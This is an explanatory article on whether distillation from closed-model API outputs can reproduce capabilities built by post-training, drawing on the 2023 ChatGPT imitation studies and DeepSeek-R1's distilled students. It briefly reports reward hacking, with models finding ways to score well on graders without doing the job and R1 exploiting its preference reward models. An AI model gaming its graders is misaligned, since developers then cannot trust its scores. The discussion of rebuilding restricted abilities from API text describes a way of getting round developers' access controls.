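# Can distillation from API outputs copy capabilities built by proprietary post-training?

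## What distillation copies and what post-training adds

Distillation is training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but a company can also distill another company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters (the "weights") of their strongest language models private and sell access through an API, a paid interface that takes in text and returns text. Anyone who buys enough of that text can train another model on it. If the student is an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and retrain, the teacher's developer cannot take back whatever the student learned.

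This matters most for abilities that a developer wants to restrict. Suppose a company trains a model to expert level in biology but lets only approved users get answers to hard biology questions. The restriction protects little if someone can use the text the API still returns to rebuild the ability in a model they run themselves, but it protects a good deal if their model only learns to sound like a biologist.

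Model builders disagree about how much capability distillation transfers. Anthropic has written that competitors can use it to acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 piece in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, quotes that passage and grants that a lab with no training pipeline of its own for some skill can gain a lot quickly, but doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in what the leading Chinese labs can do. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, is more sceptical, arguing that text from frontier models gives a cheap start on reasoning but that losing it would not hamper those labs greatly. All of them accept that the text is useful, but they disagree about how much of a strong model's ability comes from work that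 the text can't replace, which depends on how the model acquired that ability.

### Where the ability comes from

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of general text. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is nearly useless to talk to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the position of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, outputs only Bush's name and his dates in office.

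All the further training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example answers and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Human writers used to supply the examples. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert thinks that text from other models has largely replaced human writing at this stage, and that datasets have grown as a result, from about 10 million tokens in Stanford's 2023 Alpaca set to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of worked reasoning. API outputs normally enter a student model's training during SFT.

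Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For matters of taste, the grader is typically a second model trained on human comparisons of answers. For mathematics or code, it can be a check of the final result or a set of software tests. Recent recipes use several rounds of RL. According to Interconnects, the Chinese lab Z.ai trained its February 2026 model, GLM-5, by applying SFT to a base model, followed by RL on reasoning, then on agentic tasks (long jobs with tools), and then on general tasks.

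Pre-training used to take nearly all the compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU hours for pre-training and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, put the total cost at about $5.6 million. For R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same base, Lambert puts the RL at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the total, or roughly $300,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour. Post-training's share has since risen steeply, at least in some products. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that 85% of the compute in its Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. That figure includes continued pre-training, so it overstates RL. Still, Cursor could start from a base that somebody else had paid for, and so can anyone who wants to distil.

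The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing post-training. The Allen Institute for AI took about nine days to post-train its fully open model *Olmo 3* (2025), partly because it ran each stage several times to find settings by experiment, since theory offers little guidance. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only a tenth of it went into the final runs of released models. Much of the rest went into finding out what works. A follower that can learn this from the leader should be able to spend less on experiments, and Denain and Wu looked for signs of this at two Chinese companies. MiniMax put a larger share of its compute into final runs, 22.6%, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's.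 They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

Post-training also requires expensive materials. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain drew on information from 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that sell them RL tasks. A task is a prompt plus a grader, and it runs inside an environment where the model acts, such as a code repository or a working imitation of a spreadsheet program. Several of those people said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, a faithful replica of a product like Slack costs perhaps $300,000, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. The graders need many rounds of repair because models find ways to score well without doing the job. Lambert estimates that human preference judgments cost $1 to $10 or more each, and labs guard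 them as a competitive advantage. Developers also hold back reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Closed APIs used to return these traces but have mostly stopped.

API customers don't see the tasks, graders or environments used in post-training, only the trained model's responses to the prompts they think to send. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building an SFT set.

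### A target for every token, a score for every attempt

The two kinds of post-training teach in different ways, and the difference is easiest to see in what each one optimises. Write s for a prompt and u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the tokens of the teacher's answer. SFT adjusts the student's parameters θ to make this loss small:

L(θ) = −Σⱼ log p_θ(uⱼ | s, u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and everything the teacher wrote before it. Using natural logarithms, a token the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, while one it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. Training therefore corrects the student most strongly where it was unlikely to write what the teacher wrote.

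Lambert shows that, over many sampled answers, the average loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so lowering the loss moves the student towards the teacher's whole distribution of answers. Closed APIs usually withhold the teacher's token probabilities. Sampled text is enough in principle, though it gives a noisier training signal. However, the match extends only to the prompts that were sent and the text the API returned. Where the reasoning trace is missing, the student can imitate the teacher's conclusions but must find another way to reach them.

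RL, in outline, makes a different quantity large:

J(θ) = E[r(s, a)]

The prompt s comes from the pool of tasks, the answer a comes from the model being trained, and r is the grader's score for the whole attempt. E is the average over prompts and attempts. If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, J is the model's average chance of success. In practice, training recipes add terms that keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point, since a model can learn to exploit an imperfect grader's mistakes.

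SFT supplies a target at every token, while RL supplies one number at the end. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI start-up Thinking Machines, an RL attempt teaches a fixed number of bits however long it runs, O(1), while distillation on an answer of N tokens teaches O(N). A model that fails a problem after two thousand tokens of working learns from its score that something went wrong, but not whether it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. The post compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is the result, and training on a teacher's text to watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. A student model that makes an early mistake of a kind the teacher never makes is soon working from text unlike anything in its training, and the errors compound.

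Frontier developers accept the sparse signal from RL because they have no stronger model to copy. Thinking Machines describes RL as mostly search, in which most of the compute goes into trying things and working out which of them helped, and comparatively little into changing the weights. Once the search has found a good strategy, a student model can learn it directly and skip the intermediate ones. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, using sparse scores to train models that can explore and dense teaching to compress the result into a smaller model. If this is right, a developer who buys API text gets the results of the search without having to run it.

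That conclusion has two limits. Both works rely on a teacher that scores individual tokens, which is more than a closed API's customers usually get. The student may also need to do its own search. The Interconnects piece points out that RL at scale has to run on the student's own attempts, that generating them is most of the cost, and that another model's text can't replace them. On this view, distillation gives the student a starting point, but a lot of training still has to run on the student's own hardware.

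### What a model can do once in a while

RL can only strengthen what a model already sometimes gets right. Methods that compare attempts at a task get no training signal if all the attempts fail or all succeed. The people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore want tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

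pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, a single try almost always fails, but pass@64 is about 73% and pass@128 about 92%. The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using a benchmark average for p can overstate pass@k. If a model solves half the problems on a test 4% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate per try is also 2%, but its average pass@64 is only about 46%.

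Pass@k helps with an underlying disagreement over whether post-training creates abilities or brings out ones the model already gained in pre-training. Lambert calls the second view the elicitation theory, and compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, from which a good team gets far more speed over a season. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the post-training. An essay from Epoch AI argues instead that scaling up RL lets a model do things it couldn't have done before, even with unlimited attempts or thinking time. Lambert expects the elicitation theory to hold for light post-training recipes but fail for the compute-heavy ones at the frontier.

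When post-training mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, an open base model of similar quality probably has much of the same ability, and a modest amount of teacher text might be enough to bring it out. When RL has built a new ability, the teacher text has to teach the ability itself. Comparing pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) before and after training gives some indication of which case applies. If the success rate on a first try jumps while pass@k at large k hardly moves, the training has mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If pass@k also rises at large k, the model is solving problems it could not solve before, or almost never could.

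### What would count as a copy

The share of the gap closed is the student's gain on a test divided by the teacher's initial lead on that test. If a student rises from 40 to 70 and the teacher scores 80, the student has gained 30 points and closed 75% of the 40-point gap.

When the teacher and student start only two points apart, one point of noise shifts the figure by 50 percentage points. It can also pass 100%, since students sometimes beat their teachers. And it includes any gain that might have come from any decent post-training, as the OLMoE case suggests, rather than from the teacher specifically. A fair experiment would be to train a second copy of the student on comparable text from another source and compare the two.

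The share of the gap closed measures performance on one test, but a student model can replicate its teacher in several senses. It may have the same style, including tone, layout and apparent confidence. It may get the same scores on the tests that were run. Or it may have the same competence, so that it does as well as the teacher on problems that neither the student's trainers nor the testers had in mind. Thinking Machines notes, citing earlier work on imitations of proprietary models, that a student can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. High scores are better evidence of general competence than style is, but they are still weak evidence if the training text resembled the test.

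In security research, *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) draws a related distinction between accuracy (how often a copied model is right) and fidelity (how often it agrees with the original, including its mistakes). A thief wants accuracy, while someone who wants to study the original through its copy needs fidelity.

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to be competent at new tasks. Their problem is unlikely to be on any benchmark, and a convincing tone won't help solve it and may harm the project. The student model doesn't need all of the teacher's ability, only enough for the task at hand. It can therefore be dangerous after closing only half of a very large gap with the teacher, or still lack a step the task requires after closing 90% of the gap.

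The student needs to be more reliable when its answers are harder to check. A programmer can sample 64 solutions, test them, and keep one that works, so even a 2% success rate is useful. When checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory, the user needs a correct one within the first few tries, and a 2% success rate is too low to help much.

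## Imitating ChatGPT with small open models in 2023

Early in 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers could download and retrain. Within weeks, university teams had trained it on text from OpenAI's models and reported that the results nearly matched those models. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* at Stanford for under $600. They paid for 52,000 example answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter (7B) LLaMA model on them. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

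LMSYS trained *Vicuna* (2023) to imitate ChatGPT, using 70,000 conversations that people had posted on ShareGPT, a site for sharing chats. Training the 13B version cost about $300, and LMSYS claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The claim was based on GPT-4's scores out of ten for answers to 80 questions, where Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and the ratio overstates how close Vicuna came to ChatGPT. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 gave even plain LLaMA 13B, which had no imitation training, 513 of a possible 800 points. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher than Vicuna's on 55% of the questions.

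A Berkeley group, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), released a similar model, *Koala*, which human raters judged at least equal to ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons. They hoped that carefully chosen data might let small models match large closed ones. But Koala also stated falsehoods with great confidence, and they wondered whether small models pick up a large model's confident style before its accuracy. The following month, the same researchers and a couple of others published a more rigorous test of these ideas.

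### The test

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5B), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their broad training set, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. For a narrow set, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about topics with Wikipedia entries.

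About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The team had removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers, so the ratings didn't cover code, where bad answers are easy to expose by running them.

The results were very different on the benchmarks Natural Questions, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). On all three, models trained on ShareGPT-Mix did no better than their base versions, and sometimes worse, however much of the data the team used. LLaMA 13B answered 20% of Natural Questions correctly before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT answered 31%. Training on the narrow set instead raised LLaMA 13B's score to 27%, closing 64% of the gap with ChatGPT, and LLaMA 7B's from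 17% to 22%, closing 36%.

Some of that contrast probably comes from format. Natural Questions counts only exact matches as correct, which favors a model trained on terse answers over one trained on chatty ones. But format doesn't seem to explain all of the loss. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) compared LLaMA with Vicuna, and two other base models with their instruction-tuned versions, after showing each model examples of the desired answers. The tuned versions recalled facts worse on every metric.

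### Why the raters were impressed

The imitation models had learned what a ChatGPT answer looks like. Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely they matched ChatGPT's style, using a second ChatGPT answer as the ceiling. When ChatGPT's first answer used a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation trained on 150 million tokens and 83% for ChatGPT on a second try. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for plain LLaMA to 98% for the imitation, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation both explain how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on an older one. Both answers give an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation's is wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's is mostly correct.

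Crowd workers are poor at catching factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers with deliberate flaws, asked people to choose between them, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which chess uses to measure players' strength from wins and losses. Based on crowd workers' choices, 100-word answers with several major factual errors scored 1025, while correct 50-word answers scored only 970. That difference implies they would choose the false answer about 58% of the time. The major errors were obvious, and one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Among annotators with at least a master's degree, the false answers scored 892 and the correct ones 1029.

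Using a model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd's. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that, on 30 pairs of answers, four of five AI judges favoured formatted text by 17 to 40 percentage points more than human readers did. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a distilled model can still win comparisons because of its formatting.

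Refusals also transferred easily. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text than the base models because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. ChatGPT acquired its tone, layout and refusals largely in post-training, so imitation did copy these effects of post-training.

### Why knowledge moved so little

Gudibande and colleagues held a version of the elicitation theory, that fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge from pre-training. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of the pre-training data, so they saw no reason to expect it to teach LLaMA what it hadn't learned in pre-training. They also repeated earlier researchers' warning that imitating a more knowledgeable model might do harm. If the teacher's answer contains a fact the student hasn't learned, the student may learn to produce confident specifics even when it has no basis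 for them.

Later experiments support both points. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than ones that fitted what it already knew, and as it learned them, it made up more answers to other questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes the same pattern when the model was tested on facts it already knew that were not in its training examples. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy held steady.

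Still, "no improvement" was too strong as a general verdict. In a follow-up, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the Vicuna team trained LLaMA 7B on different amounts of ShareGPT text. The model picked up the style quickly, but its score on MMLU needed far more text to improve much and stayed well below GPT-3.5's. Training on only 3,000 conversations raised its score on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 marks out of ten, from 2.74 to 5.95, closing 62% of the gap to GPT-3.5's 7.94. The same training raised its MMLU score from 35.2 to 37.3, closing 6% of the gap to GPT-3.5's 70.0. Training on all the data, 370 million tokens, added almost nothing to the chat score but raised MMLU to 47.1, closing 34% of the gap.

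Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, also found gains and disputed the claim that imitation teaches only style. They trained the same LLaMA 13B on human-written text as well, which gives a rough check on how much of the gain depended on using an OpenAI model as the teacher.

| Test | LLaMA 13B | After ShareGPT | After human-written mix | ChatGPT | Gap closed by ShareGPT |
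|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 42.3 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 67.9 | 27% |
| GSM (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 27.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 20% |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 39.3 | 40.4 | 39.6 | 66.1 | 4% |
| HumanEval (coding, ten tries) | 28.6 | 34.1 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 9% |

The student trained on human-written text did slightly better than the ShareGPT student on MMLU and much better on school mathematics, so neither of those gains required a proprietary teacher. The ShareGPT student did better on coding and far better in chat. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of text-davinci-003 70.5% of the time, against 35.0% for the student trained on human writing. The comparison is imperfect because the two training sets differ in size and the human one contains a lot of worked reasoning.

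Wang and colleagues and the Vicuna team saw gains on MMLU, but Gudibande and colleagues did not, and the reason is unclear. Wang and colleagues asked the questions without giving examples first, which favours a model that has already learned to answer in the expected format. But the Vicuna team gave examples and its student models still improved, so some of the difference may come from how each team trained its models.

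### A better base or more text

Gudibande et al. and Wang et al. agreed that the base model mattered a great deal. Gudibande et al. found that moving to a larger base model raised both benchmark scores and human ratings, while more imitation data left them flat or lowered them. Wang et al. fine-tuned four base models of about 7B parameters on the same data. Pythia, pre-trained on 300 billion tokens, then solved 16% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 25% for LLaMA (one trillion tokens) and 37% for LLaMA-2 (two trillion).

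The two LLaMA models had scored nearly the same before fine-tuning, at 10% and 12%. The extra pre-training had evidently given LLaMA-2 a capability that hardly showed until fine-tuning. A student's score before distillation can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will gain.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-source developers should work on better base models instead of collecting more ChatGPT text. They also thought a company would be harder to copy if its lead came from large amounts of data and compute or from better algorithms than if it had only fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on private data.

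That makes the paper less reassuring about post-training than its title suggests. ChatGPT differed from LLaMA 13B in both its base model and its post-training, and the experiment could not separate the two. It mostly found that a few tens of thousands of conversations can't make up for a weaker base model. It provides much less evidence about a student whose base model is as good as the teacher's. In that case, Gudibande and colleagues expected that one developer could easily copy another model's persona and behaviour.

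### Orca and longer explanations

Microsoft's Orca, published in June 2023, kept the student at 13B parameters but changed its training data. The researchers prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain how they reached their answers, then trained Orca on about 5 million responses from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. They reported that on Big-Bench Hard, Orca matched ChatGPT and scored more than twice as high as Vicuna 13B. It also scored 42% higher than Vicuna on AGIEval, a collection of questions from academic and professional exams, though it was about four points behind ChatGPT on such exams. It remained behind GPT-4, the stronger of its two teachers.

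This was serious evidence against the claim that imitation copies only style, since Big-Bench Hard scores whether answers are correct. But Orca was trained on far more examples than Vicuna, and its examples had longer explanations, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered more.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the explanations mattered a lot, at least for mathematics. When they trained LLaMA 13B on 100,000 examples with human-written reasoning, its school mathematics score rose from 14.5 to 40.0. Training it instead on Alpaca's 52,000 mostly short answers lowered the score from 14.5 to 9.5. Wang and colleagues suspected that data with little or no written reasoning made the models lose some of their existing ability to reason step by step. The reasoning examples improved knowledge much less, raising the MMLU score only from 42.3 to 44.2. GPT-4 also preferred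 the resulting model's answers to text-davinci-003's only 6% of the time.

### Conditions that have changed

Distillation can now start from a far stronger student model than LLaMA 13B, which failed most school mathematics problems. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 84.8% on MATH-500, a harder set. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) then trained it on 17,000 long reasoning traces, raising its score on a competition mathematics exam from 16.7% to 56.7% (*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*).

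The teacher's text can also contain much more reasoning than a 2023 chat log did, but customers of closed APIs mostly don't get the full reasoning trace, so they are closer to the position of the 2023 imitators. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from a smaller training set and kept only the worked solutions, the student averaged 49.5 across four mathematics tests, down from 54.2 before training. However, *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability* (2025) reports clear gains in coding, mathematics and science from training on a reasoning model's answers alone, although the student didn't acquire the teacher's full range.

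Gudibande and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and acknowledged that adding RL might change their conclusions. An imitation model that scores poorly on a benchmark allowing one attempt per problem may still succeed often enough over repeated attempts for RL to improve it.

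## DeepSeek-R1: passing on reinforcement-learned reasoning as text

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that had learned to reason mainly through RL, and six smaller models that had learned much of the same skill by training on text R1 generated. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes both. Unlike the teams that imitated ChatGPT in 2023, who had to guess how OpenAI had trained it, DeepSeek built its own teacher model and tested it after each training stage. We can therefore compare what RL added with what the smaller models learned from R1's text.

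### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it applied RL directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, without showing it any example answers first. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program then checked the answers, and also rewarded the model for laying out its reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, scored each attempt relative to the others on the same question:

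Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and attempts with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then when 4 of the 16 attempts are right, Aᵢ is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. When only one is right, its Aᵢ is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American exam for strong high-school mathematicians. Its answers grew much longer, and words like "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But the answers also mixed Chinese with English and were hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in four more stages.

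First, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned the V3 base model on the result. Second, it ran RL on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Third, it sampled answers from that model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, then went back to the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on all 800,000. Finally, it ran 1,700 more steps of RL. Reward models trained on preferences scored the general answers only in the last 400 steps, because the model learned to exploit those reward models when training ran longer.

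| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat, AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | SFT on thousands of rewritten solutions | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT of the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

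Dev3 is a distillation experiment in which the student and teacher have the same base model, although DeepSeek doesn't present it this way. Dev3 had no RL of its own and learned its reasoning from text that Dev2 had written. It scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with Dev2's 74.0%, and was slightly ahead on programming and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions (71.2% to 70.7%). On these tests, training on Dev2's text gave Dev3 everything that RL had added to Dev2.

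Dev3's training had advantages that an API customer would lack. It used complete reasoning traces, DeepSeek had removed the wrong answers, and some of the general examples came from V3's own training data. Dev3 scored 24.9% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, below Dev2's 28.2%.

### Six smaller students

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. It went through the data two or three times and used no RL. The examples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. That is nearly 12 times the most the Vicuna team used in 2023. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the examples, and science only 1.3%. Creating the data took 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 142,000 for training R1-Zero and R1.

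| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
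| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the 1.5B student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, though it was well behind on science and programming. No student matched R1 on any of the four tests.

The small students were also less reliable than their best results suggest. The 7B student answered AIME problems correctly in 55.5% of individual attempts. When DeepSeek took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, the score rose to 83.3%, close to the 86.7% R1 reached by majority vote.

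### RL and distillation on the same 32B base

To test RL as an alternative to distillation, DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on the Qwen2.5-32B base model, using mathematics, code and science problems (the "RL only" row in the table). The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, close to the 50.0% scored by Alibaba's own early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The same base model distilled from R1 scored 72.6%, and it also scored highest on the other three tests.

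Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of this base model is a reasonable baseline for the student without R1's help, since it has already had ordinary post-training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured it at 26.7% on AIME 2024, 84.0% on MATH-500 and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond. Measured from this baseline, distillation closed 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA Diamond. RL alone closed 38%, 57% and 27%, respectively. These figures are approximate because the two teams tested their models in somewhat different ways.

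A likely reason for the difference is that small models make fewer good attempts for RL to reinforce. In DeepSeek's early RL experiments, a 7B model and a 16B model made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

RL can still work on a small model. In a later experiment, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B.

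The 32B comparison also doesn't equalize the total cost of the two methods, because the distilled model benefited from all the RL that DeepSeek had done on a 671-billion-parameter teacher. Someone has to do that RL once, and Guo and colleagues think that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more RL. A better RL recipe might also have raised the RL-trained 32B model's score above 47.0%. The result is most informative about a follower who can get the teacher's text, for whom distillation was clearly the better starting point.

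The DeepSeek-R1 results leave open whether a student can fully match its teacher. The 32B student scored 7 points below R1 on AIME and 9 below on GPQA Diamond, which could be due to the student's size or to the distillation method. Dev3 suggests that size was mostly responsible, since training on the same examples brought a full-sized base model up to the level of the model that wrote the reasoning. But a larger student didn't always do better. The 70B Llama model beat the 32B Qwen model by 3 points on GPQA Diamond and lost by nearly 3 on AIME. The two models differ in pre-training as well as size, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of either.

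### How much text a student needs

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to find the smallest set of examples that would work. They gathered 59,029 questions and collected a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed Google model whose API returned its reasoning at the time. They dropped badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then selected 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces.

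They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15, closing 70% of the gap to Gemini's 60.0%. Its GPQA Diamond score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. The team then raised the AIME score to 56.7% without further training, using more computation to make the model reason for longer. They did this by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop.

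The choice of examples mattered. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave an AIME score of only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000. But AIME has so few problems that the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the larger set may well have helped.

An AI grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the 1,000 examples correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn how to reason through a problem, and the student still improved.

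Smaller students seem to need far more text. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a set of reasoning examples, mostly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples each. More data kept helping. Successive 7B models trained on 17,000, 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples scored 14.3%, 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0% respectively on AIME 2024. The later sets also had better questions, and the last one used a different teacher, so dataset size can't explain the whole gain.

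The 17,000-example set in that series, which Bespoke Labs had distilled from R1, gives a more direct comparison. After training on it, the 7B student scored 14.3% on AIME 2024 and a 32B student scored 63.3%, so a set that is enough for a strong student can be of little use to a weak one.

Guha and colleagues' other findings suggest that collecting the text can be fairly simple. Asking the teacher the same question 16 times was about as useful as asking 16 different questions. Mixing many sources of questions did worse than using the best one or two. For coding questions, training on the best source gave an average score 17.2 points higher than training on the worst. None of the team's methods for removing bad answers gave a significant gain, which fits the result with Gemini's half-wrong examples.

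OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's own 7B student by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. Some of that lead may come from how the OpenThinker3 team ran the tests. They measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. With DeepSeek's figure, OpenThinker3-7B's lead on that test shrinks from 20.5 points to 4.6.

Both 7B students did worse on the following year's exam, AIME 2025. DeepSeek's student dropped from 51.3% to 38.0% and OpenThinker3 from 69.0% to 53.3%, while DeepSeek reports a drop from 79.8% to about 75% for R1. The students' larger drops could mean that their skill is less general than their teacher's, or only that the new exam was harder, since a harder exam tends to lower a middling model's score more than a strong one's. DeepSeek's figure for R1 is also based on only 15 problems.

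### The strongest model was not the best teacher

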